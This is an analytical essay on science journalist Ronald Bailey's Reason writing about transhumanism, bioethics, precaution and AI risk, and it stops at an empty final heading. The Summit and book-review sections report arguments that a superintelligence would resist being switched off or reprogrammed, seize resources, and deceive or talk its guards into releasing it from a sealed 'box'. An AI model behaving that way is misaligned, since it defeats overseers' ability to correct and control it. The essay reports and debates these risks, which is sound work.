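# Ronald Bailey's writing on transhumanism, the Singularity and AI risk in Reason magazine

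## Who is Ronald Bailey, and why does he distrust the regulation of new technology?

Ronald Bailey (born 1953) is an American science journalist who has been science correspondent of the magazine Reason since 1997. He grew up on a dairy farm in Virginia, studied philosophy and economics at the University of Virginia, dropped out of law school, and worked as an economist at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. He was a staff writer at Forbes from 1987 to 1990. Before joining Reason he also produced public television series, including *Think Tank* and *TechnoPolitics*, according to Cato Unbound, an online publication of the libertarian Cato Institute. He has been an adjunct scholar at Cato and at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. His best-known books are *Eco-Scam* (1993), an attack on predictions of environmental disaster, *Liberation Biology* (2005),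 a defence of biotechnology, and *The End of Doom* (2015), also about the environment.

Reason is a libertarian magazine with the motto "Free Minds and Free Markets". Its writers want a small state in both economic and private life. The magazine mixes reporting with argument, and Bailey openly does the same. In the interview *Liberation Biology* (2005), he told Luke Ford that he had moved towards opinion journalism throughout his career because he wanted to add his own analysis to what he saw.

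Bailey calls himself a libertarian transhumanist. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lifespan, health and abilities beyond present limits. Libertarian transhumanists also believe that individuals and markets, not governments or majorities, should decide which enhancements people use.

Many transhumanists also expect great or terrible things from artificial intelligence, and their terms appear throughout Bailey's reporting. A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every field. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would do so repeatedly and soon far surpass humans, a process he named the intelligence explosion. The Singularity is a supposed future point when smarter-than-human intelligence makes it impossible to foresee what comes next. The Singularity Institute,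 a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran the Singularity Summit conferences. Friendly AI was its early term for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humans. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means scanning a brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer. The pause letter is the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

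Bailey built up his case against regulation over several books and papers. It runs roughly like this:

1. Adults may do as they like so long as they harm nobody else, and parents may choose on behalf of their children.
2. People will always disagree about what a good human life is, so no majority has the right to vote one answer into law.
3. Regulators should therefore keep to questions of safety, efficacy, force and fraud.
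4. Nobody can foresee what a new technology will do, so a demand for proof in advance amounts to a ban.
5. Societies learn by trying things and correcting their failures, and markets and science are the best means of doing so.
6. Where harm spreads through something that nobody can own, regulation may be the best remedy left.

### Free choice for adults and their children

*Liberation Biology* covers stem cells, cloning, engineered crops, drugs that alter the mind, and research that might let people live healthily for 200 years or more. In it, Bailey criticises the "bioconservatives", thinkers such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama who fear that biotechnology will damage human dignity. Fight Aging!, in *Science & Theology News Peers at Liberation Biology*, reports his view that their "fears are vastly exaggerated". He told Ford that this is because everyone can see the benefits, such as cures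 and healthier children, while the alleged dangers remain vague. The objections he respects concern safety and informed consent. He added that people once opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthesia in childbirth, the contraceptive pill and in vitro fertilisation, all of which the public now accepts. His examples are accurate but one-sided, since they leave out thalidomide and the lobotomy.

Bailey applies this argument to embryo selection. The book has a chapter called "Hooray for Designer Babies!", and *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy*, a 2009 workshop paper that Reason published, describes a real case. A 30-year-old geneticist carried a gene for early-onset Alzheimer's disease. Her father, a sister and a brother had already succumbed to it, and she could expect to lose her own mind by 40. She had embryos tested for the gene, a procedure called preimplantation genetic diagnosis,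 and doctors implanted only those without it. She gave birth to a healthy girl.

The bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn called this a "social decision" that needed more oversight. Bailey answered that every decision to have a child has social consequences, and that nobody wants neighbours and regulators to review them all. He also rejected the complaint that the child never consented, since no child consents to its genes, and surgeons already operate on fetuses with spina bifida on the assumption that the child would agree.

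He then extends presumed consent from cures to improvements. In *The Case for Enhancing People* (2011), an essay in The New Atlantis, a journal whose writers are mostly hostile to enhancement, he imagined genes that would add twenty points to a child's IQ and thought it reasonable to presume that the child would consent to them. He drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that every rational person wants certain "primary goods", such as liberty and health, whatever else they want. Benjamin Storey replied in the same journal, in *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos* (2011), that such a list brings a value judgment into a supposedly neutral argument, since a very powerful imagination, for example, is a mixed blessing. Storey also pointed out that genetic engineering can free a child from the accidents of nature only by subjecting the child to other people's decisions.

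This does little to weaken the Alzheimer's case, because it is hard to think of any plan of life that early dementia would serve. It does more to weaken the case for the twenty IQ points. *Beadle Bailey*, a hostile column in The American Spectator, quotes Bailey as saying that parents may generally use safe biotechnology to alter their children's personalities too. A change so far removed from disease rests on the parents' taste, whatever the child is supposed to have agreed to.

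A friendlier reviewer found a different gap in Bailey's argument. Reason's *Two Cheers for Ronald Bailey's Liberation Biology* quotes the review, which pointed to China and India, where ultrasound and other techniques helped parents choose sons and far more boys than girls were born. Bailey had noted that the United States had no such problem, but the reviewer was rightly worried about the principle. No single couple causes the harm, so a rule against harming others would not prevent it.

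Bailey's defense of longer lives relies on people being able to change their minds. In the 2011 essay, he wrote that if immortality proved as empty as the environmental writer Bill McKibben expects, "Death always remains an option." The political scientist Diana Schaub had raised the possibility of dictators who never die, and Bailey thought it wiser to prevent tyranny than to keep everyone mortal. Storey observed that prevention sometimes fails. Storey's argument is stronger, because the option to end one's own long life doesn't let the subjects of an ageless dictator end his rule.

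### Rights before majorities

Bailey made the political half of the argument to fellow transhumanists in June 2010, at the H+ Summit at Harvard. He was arguing against an ally, the bioethicist James Hughes, who holds that strong democracy will best protect people who want to enhance themselves. Bailey argued that democracy was instead a threat to them. Several leading democracies with universal health care, including Germany and France, had banned techniques that remained legal in the United States. Two weeks before the conference, the Ohio Senate had voted to ban human-animal hybrids. The bill would have outlawed kinds of work scientists had already done, such as putting a human nucleus into an emptied cow egg or injecting human stem cells into mice to model brain disease.

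He placed these bans in a longer history of American majorities outlawing abortion, forbidding marriage between blacks and whites, sterilising people they thought unfit, and making gay sex a crime. He told the audience that courts, rather than voters, had lifted such laws. He concluded that transhumanists should trust liberalism, by which he meant constitutional limits on what any majority may do.

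Bailey's philosophical argument in the 2009 paper also draws on Rawls. A "reasonable comprehensive doctrine" is a coherent view of the religious, philosophical and moral sides of life that ranks some values above others and develops over time. Nobody can prove such a doctrine true to everyone's satisfaction, so reasonable people will not use the state to suppress a rival one. Bailey argues that transhumanism is such a doctrine and deserves the same toleration as a religion.

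His example of what happens otherwise is the Whitaker family of Sheffield. Their son Charlie had a rare anaemia and needed a blood transfusion every three weeks. In 2002 they asked Britain's fertility regulator for permission to select an embryo whose tissue would match his. The regulator refused on ethical grounds, so the Whitakers went to the United States for the procedure. Their son James was born in June 2003, and Charlie received stem cells from James's umbilical cord. According to Bailey, both boys were healthy six years later. Under his rule, the regulator could have asked only whether the procedure was safe and effective.

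The Whitaker case is strong, but Bailey's historical argument is weaker than he made it sound. He counts 38 states that banned interracial marriage by the 1920s and 16 that still did when the Supreme Court struck down the bans in 1967, so 22 states had already dropped theirs, most of them through their legislatures. He also records that the Court upheld forced sterilisation in 1927 and Georgia's sodomy law in 1986. Majorities do oppress minorities, as he says, but judges have not reliably protected them, and voters have sometimes changed their minds without a court order.

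Critics on the left object to both Bailey's doubts about voting and the outcome he wants. The Center for Genetics and Society, in *Libertarians Diss Democracy*, fears a society of genetic elites and unenhanced commoners. Bailey replies that equality before the law never depended on equal biology, and that early enhancements will probably be pills that almost anyone can get.

Storey, drawing on Alexis de Tocqueville, argues that a majority can coerce people without passing a law. Once most parents enhance their children, those who refuse may be in the same position as people who refuse vaccines. Bailey opposes both requiring and banning enhancement, and cites the Amish as proof that a free society leaves room to opt out. Storey thinks the example proves the opposite, since people would have to live like the Amish to opt out.

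### The embryo question

The New Atlantis (2010), whose correspondent attended the Harvard talk, objected that putting rights before votes settles nothing until somebody has decided who holds the rights. Bailey had counted restrictions on embryonic stem cell research as democratic tyranny but showed no concern about tyranny over the embryos. The correspondent argued that such laws protect a vulnerable minority if embryos are human beings, and that Bailey had assumed the answer to that question without discussing it. In the comments below the article, the correspondent acknowledged that *Liberation Biology* might address this.

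Bailey used the title "Are Stem Cells Babies?" for a 2001 Reason column and later for a book chapter. In the column, he answered that they are babies only if every other cell in the body is one too. Cloning has made it possible in principle to grow a person from a skin cell, which has the same complete set of genes as an embryo. The two differ in which genes are active and in their surroundings. He argued that if the potential to become a person gave an embryo rights, it would also give them to skin cells, which is absurd.

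He added two arguments in *Is Heaven Populated Chiefly by the Souls of Embryos?* (Reason, 2004). Between 60 and 80 percent of naturally conceived embryos leave the womb unnoticed, and nobody treats this as a public health disaster. Bailey also expects that everyone knows which to choose if a rescuer in a burning fertility clinic can save either a three-year-old or a dish of ten embryos.

So the charge that he never considered the question is true only of the talk. Patrick Lee and Robert P. George disputed his skin-cell argument in National Review, as Reason's *Argumentum ad Italicum* records. One difficulty is that a skin cell must be turned into something else before it can develop, whereas an embryo in a womb is already developing. Natural loss also proves little, since nearly 18 percent of American boys born in 1900 died before their first birthday, a figure Bailey cites elsewhere, and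 their high death rate did not make them less human.

Bailey's argument ultimately depends on the test he gave Ford, that a person is a being with a more or less normally working human brain. He allowed that self-aware computers might also earn a higher moral standing one day. The test is defensible, and many philosophers hold something like it, but it is still one contested view of what a human being is, and Bailey meant his second step to keep the state from choosing among such views.

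### Precaution and the limits of foresight

The precautionary principle is the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers have shown that it is safe enough. In *The End of Doom*, a podcast about his book (Burrus, Powell and Bailey, 2015), Bailey summarizes the principle as "never do anything for the first time". When co-host Aaron Ross Powell asked whether people should proceed with caution, Bailey said no.

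He came to this view after seeing predictions fail. As a student in the 1970s, he read that famines were coming and mines would soon be exhausted. About twenty years later, while at Forbes, he asked the forecasters what had happened. The biologist Paul Ehrlich told him that the famines would still come, between 2000 and 2010. Bailey concluded that people are terrible at forecasting. He says that in 1900, Einstein, Edison and Marie Curie could not have predicted what energy the world would use in 2015, because most of the machines that would use that energy did not yet exist. He later drew on his experience with the forecasters to question warnings about AI.

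Nobody can therefore satisfy a rule that requires foresight. In practice, Bailey argues, such a rule keeps people on older technologies, which have dangers of their own. For instance, farmers who aren't allowed to plant engineered crops need more land, and they clear forests to get it. He would let people try new technologies, because markets gather scattered knowledge through prices, science tests claims, and people learn more from failures than from successes. Wealth also helps, because a rich society can afford to repair its mistakes.

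In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He argues that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, since action and inaction both create risks. Bailey's joke does not apply to the weaker version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which is quoted in *Precautions & nature*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Under that version, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

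He also doesn't reject precaution everywhere. His 2009 paper left regulators free to judge safety and efficacy "as they have traditionally done", and American regulators have traditionally required companies to prove both before selling a new medicine. Either he objects to less than his slogan suggests, or the third and fourth steps of his argument conflict.

Poor foresight is also a problem for Bailey's position, because if nobody can predict what a technology will do, nobody can predict that its failures will be small enough to learn from. Bailey half concedes this in the podcast. He says he cannot guarantee that no technology will bring catastrophe, and he names nuclear war as a possible one, but he adds that the bombs do not go off by themselves. That remark is reassuring only about machines that do nothing until somebody uses them.

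### The exception for the ozone layer

Bailey does accept regulation for one kind of problem, environmental damage, which he told his hosts arises where nobody owns the resource being damaged, such as the air or a river. Governments can turn such a commons into private property, which he prefers, or regulate it. He thinks the American clean-air rules probably cost more than necessary but grants that they helped.

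Bailey went further with the ozone layer, backing the international treaty that banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In *Eco-Scam*, a book otherwise scornful of environmental alarm, he wrote that it made sense to phase them out. When the journal Science reported in 2016 that the ozone layer was recovering, he explained in Reason that he had backed the treaty because pollution of the atmosphere makes it very hard to assign property rights. Because no one can own part of the stratosphere, there is no owner to sue whoever damages it.

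Bailey does not raise the question himself, but his reason for accepting a treaty on CFCs, the absence of workable property rights, seems to apply at least as well to engineered viruses and to AI systems that escape their makers' control. Such a virus would cross property lines all over the world, and such an AI system might too. The victims could not have bargained with the people who took the risk, and there might be no one left to sue.

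But the ozone case had other features that made regulation easy for a believer in trial and error to accept. Scientists had found the hole over Antarctica before governments signed the treaty in 1987, the ban covered a short list of known chemicals, and the damage was slow enough to reverse. Governments were correcting a visible failure, which is how Bailey thinks people learn. A danger that gave no such warning would meet his condition for regulation but leave no chance to learn from failure first, and his six steps include no way to resolve that conflict.

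## What did he report from the Singularity Summits and the Oxford risk conference?

Between 2007 and 2009, Bailey attended three conferences where speakers warned of this danger, a machine that might kill everyone before anyone could learn from the mistake. Two were Singularity Summits. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded the series in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, who both appear in Bailey's reports. His known Summit reports cover the second meeting, in San Francisco in 2007, and the fourth, in New York in 2009. The other conference, in Oxford in July 2008, was about global catastrophic risks.

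### San Francisco, September 2007

Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the audience at about 600. They heard Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Singularity Institute, divide thinking about the Singularity into three schools:

- The Event Horizon school follows the novelist Vernor Vinge, who compared the Singularity to a black hole, since nobody outside one can see past its edge.
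- Accelerationists, of whom Kurzweil is the best known, hold that information technology improves exponentially. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, not lose out to them.
- The Intelligence Explosion school follows I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines.

Bailey quoted Yudkowsky as saying that the schools "support each other". In a written version from the same month, Yudkowsky (2007) added that only their core claims do, and that their strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099 is predicting what the Event Horizon school considers unpredictable, and is assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break. Without Yudkowsky's qualification, readers could easily take evidence of faster computers as evidence for all three schools.

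Computers process information far faster than brains do, so Yudkowsky also imagined a mind running a million times faster than ours. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so such a mind would do a year's thinking in roughly 31 seconds. The arithmetic is right, but the thought experiment assumes that somebody has already written a program that thinks as well as a person. A fast thinker would also still have to wait for experiments and factories.

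Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress in general was accelerating. He pointed out that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year for a century and that life expectancy showed no acceleration. Kurzweil replied by video link that he was mostly talking about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. Bailey called the second point "excellent" and illustrated it by comparing the Apple II, which cost $2,275 in 1977, with a far better iMac that cost $1,149 in 2007. But Norvig had not denied that computers improve quickly, and Kurzweil did not address the life expectancy figures.

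Bailey also left out the part of Norvig's talk that bore most directly on AI. An attendee's blog post, *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), says Norvig searched academic papers for "AI" together with "unlike previous". He found that researchers had been claiming breakthroughs in much the same way since 1968, so he saw no sign that the field was about to discover something major and expected "a period, not a point".

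The most worrying talk came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Readers can check Bailey's summary against the transcript, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007). Omohundro began with the rational agent of economics, which scores possible futures by how well they serve its goals and picks the action with the best expected score. He argued that a self-improving AI would come to resemble this agent whatever its original design, because it would remove any habit that wasted its resources. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, but a machine able to rewrite itself would fix such a flaw.

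Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and energy. From this Omohundro derived four "drives" that such a machine would have even if nobody programmed them in:

- Efficiency: it would get more out of the resources it already had.
- Self-preservation: a chess program that somebody has switched off wins no games, so it would resist being switched off.
- Acquisition: it would try to get more resources.
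- Creativity: it would look for new ways to reach its goals.

Omohundro called acquisition the source of "most of the scary scenarios". A chess-playing machine could threaten people without hating them, because more matter and energy would help it play better and people are using some of both. Bailey likewise concluded that such AIs could be "dangerously competitive with humans". He added that if Omohundro was right, there were good reasons to doubt that a relentless maximiser would be friendly to people, who are not perfectly efficient.

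Omohundro called the article "thoughtful", and it presents his argument fairly. But it omits his qualification that a machine would not follow a drive if its explicit goals gave it enough reason not to, and his suggestion that designers could build limits on resource use into those goals. Bailey also made the remedy sound easier than Omohundro did; in his version, people should try to teach AIs values such as love and compassion. Omohundro compared the task to making a wish to a genie, who grants what you ask for even if it is not what you want.

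Bailey also reported that Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine AIs with the values of ancient Greece. Such AIs would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. J. Storrs Hall, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, therefore wanted to give machines something like a conscience instead of fixed rules. He also wanted their source code open to inspection, much as outside auditors inspect a corporation's books.

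Near the end, Bailey responded to Charles Harper of the Templeton Foundation, who had argued that science creates new powers faster than cultures learn to use them well. Bailey said modern history suggests the opposite, since more people than ever are wealthy, educated and free, and violence per person has fallen. But those are averages, and Harper's worry also covers a single misuse of an unusually powerful technology, such as a nuclear war that follows decades of falling violence. Bailey also noted that governments caused most of the 262 million violent deaths of the twentieth century, using "pretty crude technologies". He meant this as a criticism of governments, but it also supports Harper's argument.

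James Hughes, Bailey's opponent in the later debate about democracy, suggested that perhaps only governments should own the most dangerous AIs, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey objected that governments can be psychopaths too, and doubted that anyone could permanently stop malicious people from building AIs in secret. If no one can, he concluded, everyone should support the Singularity Institute's efforts to create a friendly AI first.

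Thiel made a similar argument when Bailey interviewed him between sessions. In Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, he said that if virtuous people gave up AI, evil people would develop it, and that only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban. He funded the Institute because its benefits were too distant and too widely spread for a company to profit from them.

Bailey's case against a ban is stronger than his case for the Institute. If nobody can stop secret projects, a friendly AI helps only if it can restrain or outmatch later hostile ones, and Bailey did not explain how it would. He also gave no reason to think this small nonprofit could succeed. He was recommending a kind of precaution, since the Institute wanted to make a technology safe before anyone built it, but the work fitted his libertarian principles because it was private and restricted nobody.

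Bailey also chose the proposal from Hughes that a libertarian could most easily reject, government ownership. In the transcript, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), Hughes raised it near the end as a thought "for discussion later". He spent more time on a global system for detecting rogue software and on existing export controls. He also called it magical thinking to expect "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab to solve the world's problems. Bailey left out the detection system, the export controls and the joke, and his conclusion comes close to the hope that Hughes was mocking.

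Some of Bailey's numbers are doubtful too. Omohundro put attendance at about 1,000. Citing Hughes, Bailey wrote that the Storm worm, a malicious program then spreading online, had infected over 50 million computers. In the transcript, Hughes gives figures of up to two million infected machines and 56 million infected messages at the worm's peak.

### Oxford, July 2008

The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hosted the risk conference and paid for Bailey's travel. He disclosed this at the end of each of his three dispatches, starting with *TEOTWAWKI!* in Reason, and said the institute had set no conditions on his reporting. Despite the funding, he ridiculed the keynote speaker.

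That speaker was Sir Crispin Tickell, a retired British diplomat who warned of overpopulation, shortages of fresh water, climate change and the loss of species. In Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Bailey called him "an old-fashioned Green catastrophist" and checked his claims. Tickell expected wars over water, so Bailey quoted a specialist in water conflicts who said water is too important to fight over. Tickell also hoped the world's population would fall to 2.5 billion by 2100. Bailey noted that this was the population in 1950, when Tickell was twenty, and asked whether he was simply nostalgic.

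During the questions after his lecture, Tickell said he had heard that Paul Ehrlich now admitted to getting the timing of his population bomb wrong. Later, over wine, Bailey told him that Ehrlich had said the same thing in 1990. By Bailey's account, Tickell then remembered an urgent appointment elsewhere. Bailey's account of the lecture is incomplete. In his own summary, published in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), Tickell acknowledges that most of the problems people have created have solutions.

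Yudkowsky spoke on the last morning, and Bailey treated him quite differently. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, Yudkowsky described a vast space of possible minds in which all human minds form a small dot, so that two AIs could differ from each other far more than people differ from chimpanzees. An AI with access to its own source code could rapidly improve itself. He then listed what would make an unfriendly superintelligence unlike other disasters:

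- There would be no final battle, because the AI would simply kill everyone.
- There would be nowhere to hide, because it could find people anywhere.
- There would be no learning curve, because people would get only one chance to make a friendly AI.

The last claim conflicts directly with Bailey's faith in trial and error, but it depends on how quickly a machine would go from harmless to unstoppable. People would have no useful warning if the change took hours, but over years, weaker machines would fail first in ways that people could survive and study, and Bailey's method could work. Yudkowsky argued that the change would be rapid because of an intelligence explosion, but nobody could test that argument in 2008.

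Bailey did not discuss the conflict. He reported that Yudkowsky thought AI practically inevitable, since nobody can control the spread of computers, and thought neither money nor regulations offered an easy solution. Yudkowsky's main recommendation was more mathematical research on friendly AI, which Bailey called "somewhat self-serving". After Hughes wondered aloud when gunmen would start hunting AI researchers to prevent the future of the *Terminator* films, Bailey joked that he might stop covering the Institute's conferences. But he did not check any of Yudkowsky's claims against another expert, though he had done so with Tickell's. One fair reason is that he could look up the record of environmental forecasts, while nobody had yet built a superintelligence. Years later he openly disagreed with Yudkowsky.

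Another speaker, Jonathan Wiener of Duke University, addressed the conflict directly. He argued that societies eventually learn to handle pollution and overused resources because they can see warnings, which they don't get before rare extreme disasters. He called these disasters "tragedies of the uncommons". Bailey listed the topic among the upcoming talks in his second dispatch but left it out of his final one.

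He gave most of that last article to nuclear weapons, AI and nanotechnology. Engineered pandemics got part of one sentence, although participants considered them a serious danger. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report an informal poll at the conference about disasters before 2100. These are the median guesses:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | Human extinction |
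|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 5% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 1% |

Participants put the overall risk of extinction at 19 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution, partly because the results left out people who skipped a question. Still, the poll supports Bailey's decision to present AI and nanotechnology as the main threats to human survival. It also suggests that he neglected a disaster participants thought three times as likely as AI to kill a million people.

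Brooks (2008), who covered the same conference for New Scientist, came away reassured, writing in *The end of the world is not nigh* that "we may never have been safer". Both men heard Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund speak about nuclear war. Brooks stressed Cirincione's view that the threat was lower than it had been for 15 years. Bailey mentioned that arsenals had shrunk, but gave more space to an unauthorised launch from a Russian submarine, a near miss in 1995 and the death toll of a full exchange. Brooks gave AI only a few lines and described the risk as unquantifiable. Bailey's report was surprisingly dark for a writer who made his name attacking predictions of doom.

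### New York, October 2009

Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* is Bailey's report on the fourth Summit, which he thought drew about 900 people. Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 attendees and a weekend ticket price of $498. Bailey's tone was affectionate, and he called the crowd a "happy band of technophiles, futurists, transhumanists", but he began the report with the threat to human life.

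Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute said in the opening talk that a superintelligence might get rid of people because their matter is not arranged in the best way for its goals. This is Omohundro's acquisition drive again, with human bodies among the resources. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) also found "plenty of reasons to worry" in the opening session. The science blogger Razib Khan, in his own *Singularity Summit 2009*, thought the talk was hurried at the end and "not too surprising", since he already knew the Institute's work.

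Bailey then presented whole brain emulation as one way to get friendly AIs, by building them from people. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, laid out a technical roadmap. He admitted nobody knew whether an exact emulation would have a mind, and said he would not be the first volunteer. The neural engineer Randal Koene described slicing a brain thinly, scanning the slices and rebuilding it in a computer. This would destroy the original brain, so he also suggested gradually replacing it with tiny machines to preserve the person's sense of continuity.

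The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an upload would still be the same person if it kept the same functional organisation. He also imagined a superintelligence reconstructing someone from old videos, blog posts and restaurant receipts. These proposals deal mainly with survival and identity, and do little to show that a copied mind would be safe, because people are not reliably friendly. Hughes had said in San Francisco that humans with superintelligence would need to be friendly too.

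Chalmers proposed running AIs not made from people inside a sealed computing environment, watching how they develop, and releasing them only if they turn out to be nice. Kurzweil objected that the watchers would have to look inside, and that an AI would notice them and could then manipulate them into letting it out. As Bailey put it, the machine could pretend to be friendly and "then zap us". Bailey offered no answer to the objection.

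Thiel opened his talk by asking for a show of hands on seven fears. Bailey estimated the results by eye, and so did the correspondent of The New Atlantis. Their figures for five of the fears can be set side by side:

| Fear | Bailey | The New Atlantis |
|---|---|---|
| The Singularity takes too long | 30% | 30% |
| Biotech disaster or terrorism | 30% | 30% |
| War in the Middle East | 25% | 20% |
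| A totalitarian state | 10% | 15% |
| Robots kill humans | 5% | 10% |

Bailey also gave 5 percent each to runaway global warming and to "grey goo", tiny machines that eat all living matter. His seven figures add up to 110 percent, and the five in The New Atlantis add up to 105. Both observers were guessing, and some people may have raised their hands more than once. Bailey wrote that Thiel asked which fear worried people most, whereas the other correspondent understood that they could raise their hands for any fear they had. Both accounts rank the fears in the same order. The audience was far more afraid of AI arriving late than of hostile AI, which was the organisation's own concern.

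The New Atlantis reported laughter and applause when people voted for a slow Singularity as the outcome they feared. Notaro (2009), however, said in *Singularity Summit Coverage* that he had raised his hand "with all seriousness", because a superintelligence could solve most of the world's problems. Thiel, who shared the fear, argued that rich countries could not meet their future needs without rapid technological progress, and that Americans might otherwise have to save 40 percent of their incomes and retire at 80.

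Bailey passed this argument on without comment. He was quicker to challenge a pessimist like Tickell than an optimist like Thiel. The New Atlantis's correspondent asked Thiel what would happen when growth reached its limits, and Thiel said people would have to deal with that then. The correspondent compared his reasoning to that of a poker player who claims a pot with a losing hand because he has already promised the winnings to his landlord. The correspondent had a point, because needing growth doesn't show that growth will come.

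His choice of talks also made the Singularity seem closer than the audience thought it was. Khan covered about thirty sessions, and Bailey's report names seven speakers. Bailey opened his article with "The singularity grows nigh" and left out a talk by the engineer Itamar Arel, who expected human-level AI in perhaps ten years. When Arel asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed with him.

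In 2007 he ended his report by asking readers to support the Singularity Institute. This time he added no opinion of his own and ended with Salamon, who compared controlling an intelligence explosion to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb.

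## Why did he praise Bostrom's warning in 2014 and oppose an AI pause in 2023?

In 2014, Bailey wrote that Nick Bostrom had made "a strong case" that surviving the intelligence explosion is the essential task of the age. In 2023, he advised readers to take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". He never supported a ban on AI research, so his policy position hardly changed. But he took the warnings less seriously, and his main argument in 2023 would have counted against Bostrom's case too.

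Bailey praised Bostrom's warning in *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, his Reason review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He advised against a pause in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, his column in the July 2023 issue about the pause letter.

| Question | 2014 review | 2023 column |
|---|---|---|
| Could people correct a superintelligence once it was running? | Most likely not | Not discussed |
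| When should people work out how to control AI? | Before switching it on, on Bostrom's argument | As failures appear |
| How seriously should readers take the warnings? | Bostrom argues "cogently" | With "a grain of salt" |
| Should research slow down? | Reports that Bostrom thinks so, takes no side | No |

### The books he praised in 2014

Bailey reviewed two frightening books about AI in 2014. The first review, *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, covered *Our Final Invention* by the documentary maker James Barrat, who thinks machines far smarter than people will almost certainly turn on humanity. Bailey called the book "terrific". He was persuaded that such a machine could talk its guards into releasing it, and he regretted that most research organisations ignored the problem. But he agreed with Barrat that the world could not give up AI research, because "rogue regimes and criminal organizations"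 would continue it in secret. He called himself a technological optimist at heart, and said the book had given him much to think about.

Bailey began the Bostrom review with Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which people have destroyed all thinking machines and put to death anyone who builds another. He asked whether humanity should allow intelligent machines at all, but never gave a direct answer. He spent most of the review on why such a machine would be hard to control.

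A machine with a goal has a reason to protect that goal, because it would stop pursuing it if given a different one. Bostrom therefore expects a superintelligence to resist anyone who tries to reprogram it. Its developers would have only one chance to get its goals right, before they start it.

Like Barrat, Bostrom expects a machine sealed in a "box" to persuade people to release it. Its developers could instead choose its goals, but a machine told to maximise human pleasure might fill vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and dose them with drugs for ever. Bostrom prefers to instruct the machine less directly, by telling it to achieve whatever people would have wished for if they had thought about it long and carefully.

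Bailey concluded that Bostrom was "most likely right" in his central claim that nobody could turn off a running superintelligence or change its goals. But he thought it unlikely that everyone would agree, as Bostrom hoped, to develop superintelligence only for the common good, given the rivalry between countries and companies.

Bailey's main objection was to Bostrom's dismissal of links between brains and computers. Bostrom considered them medically risky and argued that even a safe link would not produce superintelligence, because natural brains are too limited. Bailey replied that tiny robots might one day connect brains to huge amounts of computing power. Machines would then do most of the thinking, while the brain supplied the values and goals.

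This would be an attractive way to keep control if it arrived in time and if a person could stay in charge of a machine that did most of the thinking. But Bailey expected the tiny robots "later in this century", and in the Barrat review he had found a strong case for human-level AI within a couple of decades, so by his own dates the independent machines would probably come first. Reason cut the objection to one sentence in the December 2014 print issue.

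### From Bostrom to ChatGPT

Reading Bostrom did not make Bailey more cautious about technology in general. In June 2015 he reviewed a book for Reason by Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach, who worries that technology is slipping out of control. In the review, *Riding the Techstorm*, Bailey wrote that progress was "going way too slowly".

In early 2016 Bailey wrote a post for Reason about AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had beaten the European champion at the board game Go five games to none. Its neural networks had learned from human games and then from games against itself. Bailey quoted a warning in a Nature editorial that people could hardly check how such a machine reached its decisions and would have to take them on faith. He asked whether an age of "computational thaumaturgy", or miracle-working, was about to begin. He did not connect this problem with his belief in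 trial and error, though people learn much less from a failure when they cannot find its cause.

Later that year Bailey reviewed *The Age of Em* by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson expects whole brain emulations, or "ems", to run an economy that doubles in size every month, with many copies made for a single task and then erased. Hanson thought the copies would accept this, but Bailey's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, called erasure "a huge potential source of conflict" because each copy would be a fully aware mind. Bailey raised the point again at a Cato Institute event with Hanson in June, as he noted in *Ronald Bailey and Robin Hanson Talk Robot Overlords at Cato*.

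In the review, Bailey also described a disagreement that became important in 2023. Hanson thought a direct jump to superintelligence was unlikely, while Bostrom thought it possible and extremely dangerous. Bailey did not take a side and wrote only that with artificial superintelligence, "all bets are off".

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bailey was delighted. In *Welcoming Our New Chatbot Overlords* (2023), a column for the April issue, he described the sonnet it had written for him about Gilgamesh's failed quest for immortality. He also reported its false claim that elephants lay eggs. The worst danger he named was cheap, automated propaganda. He predicted that large language models "will get better and better", but he said nothing about extinction.

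### Four failed prophecies
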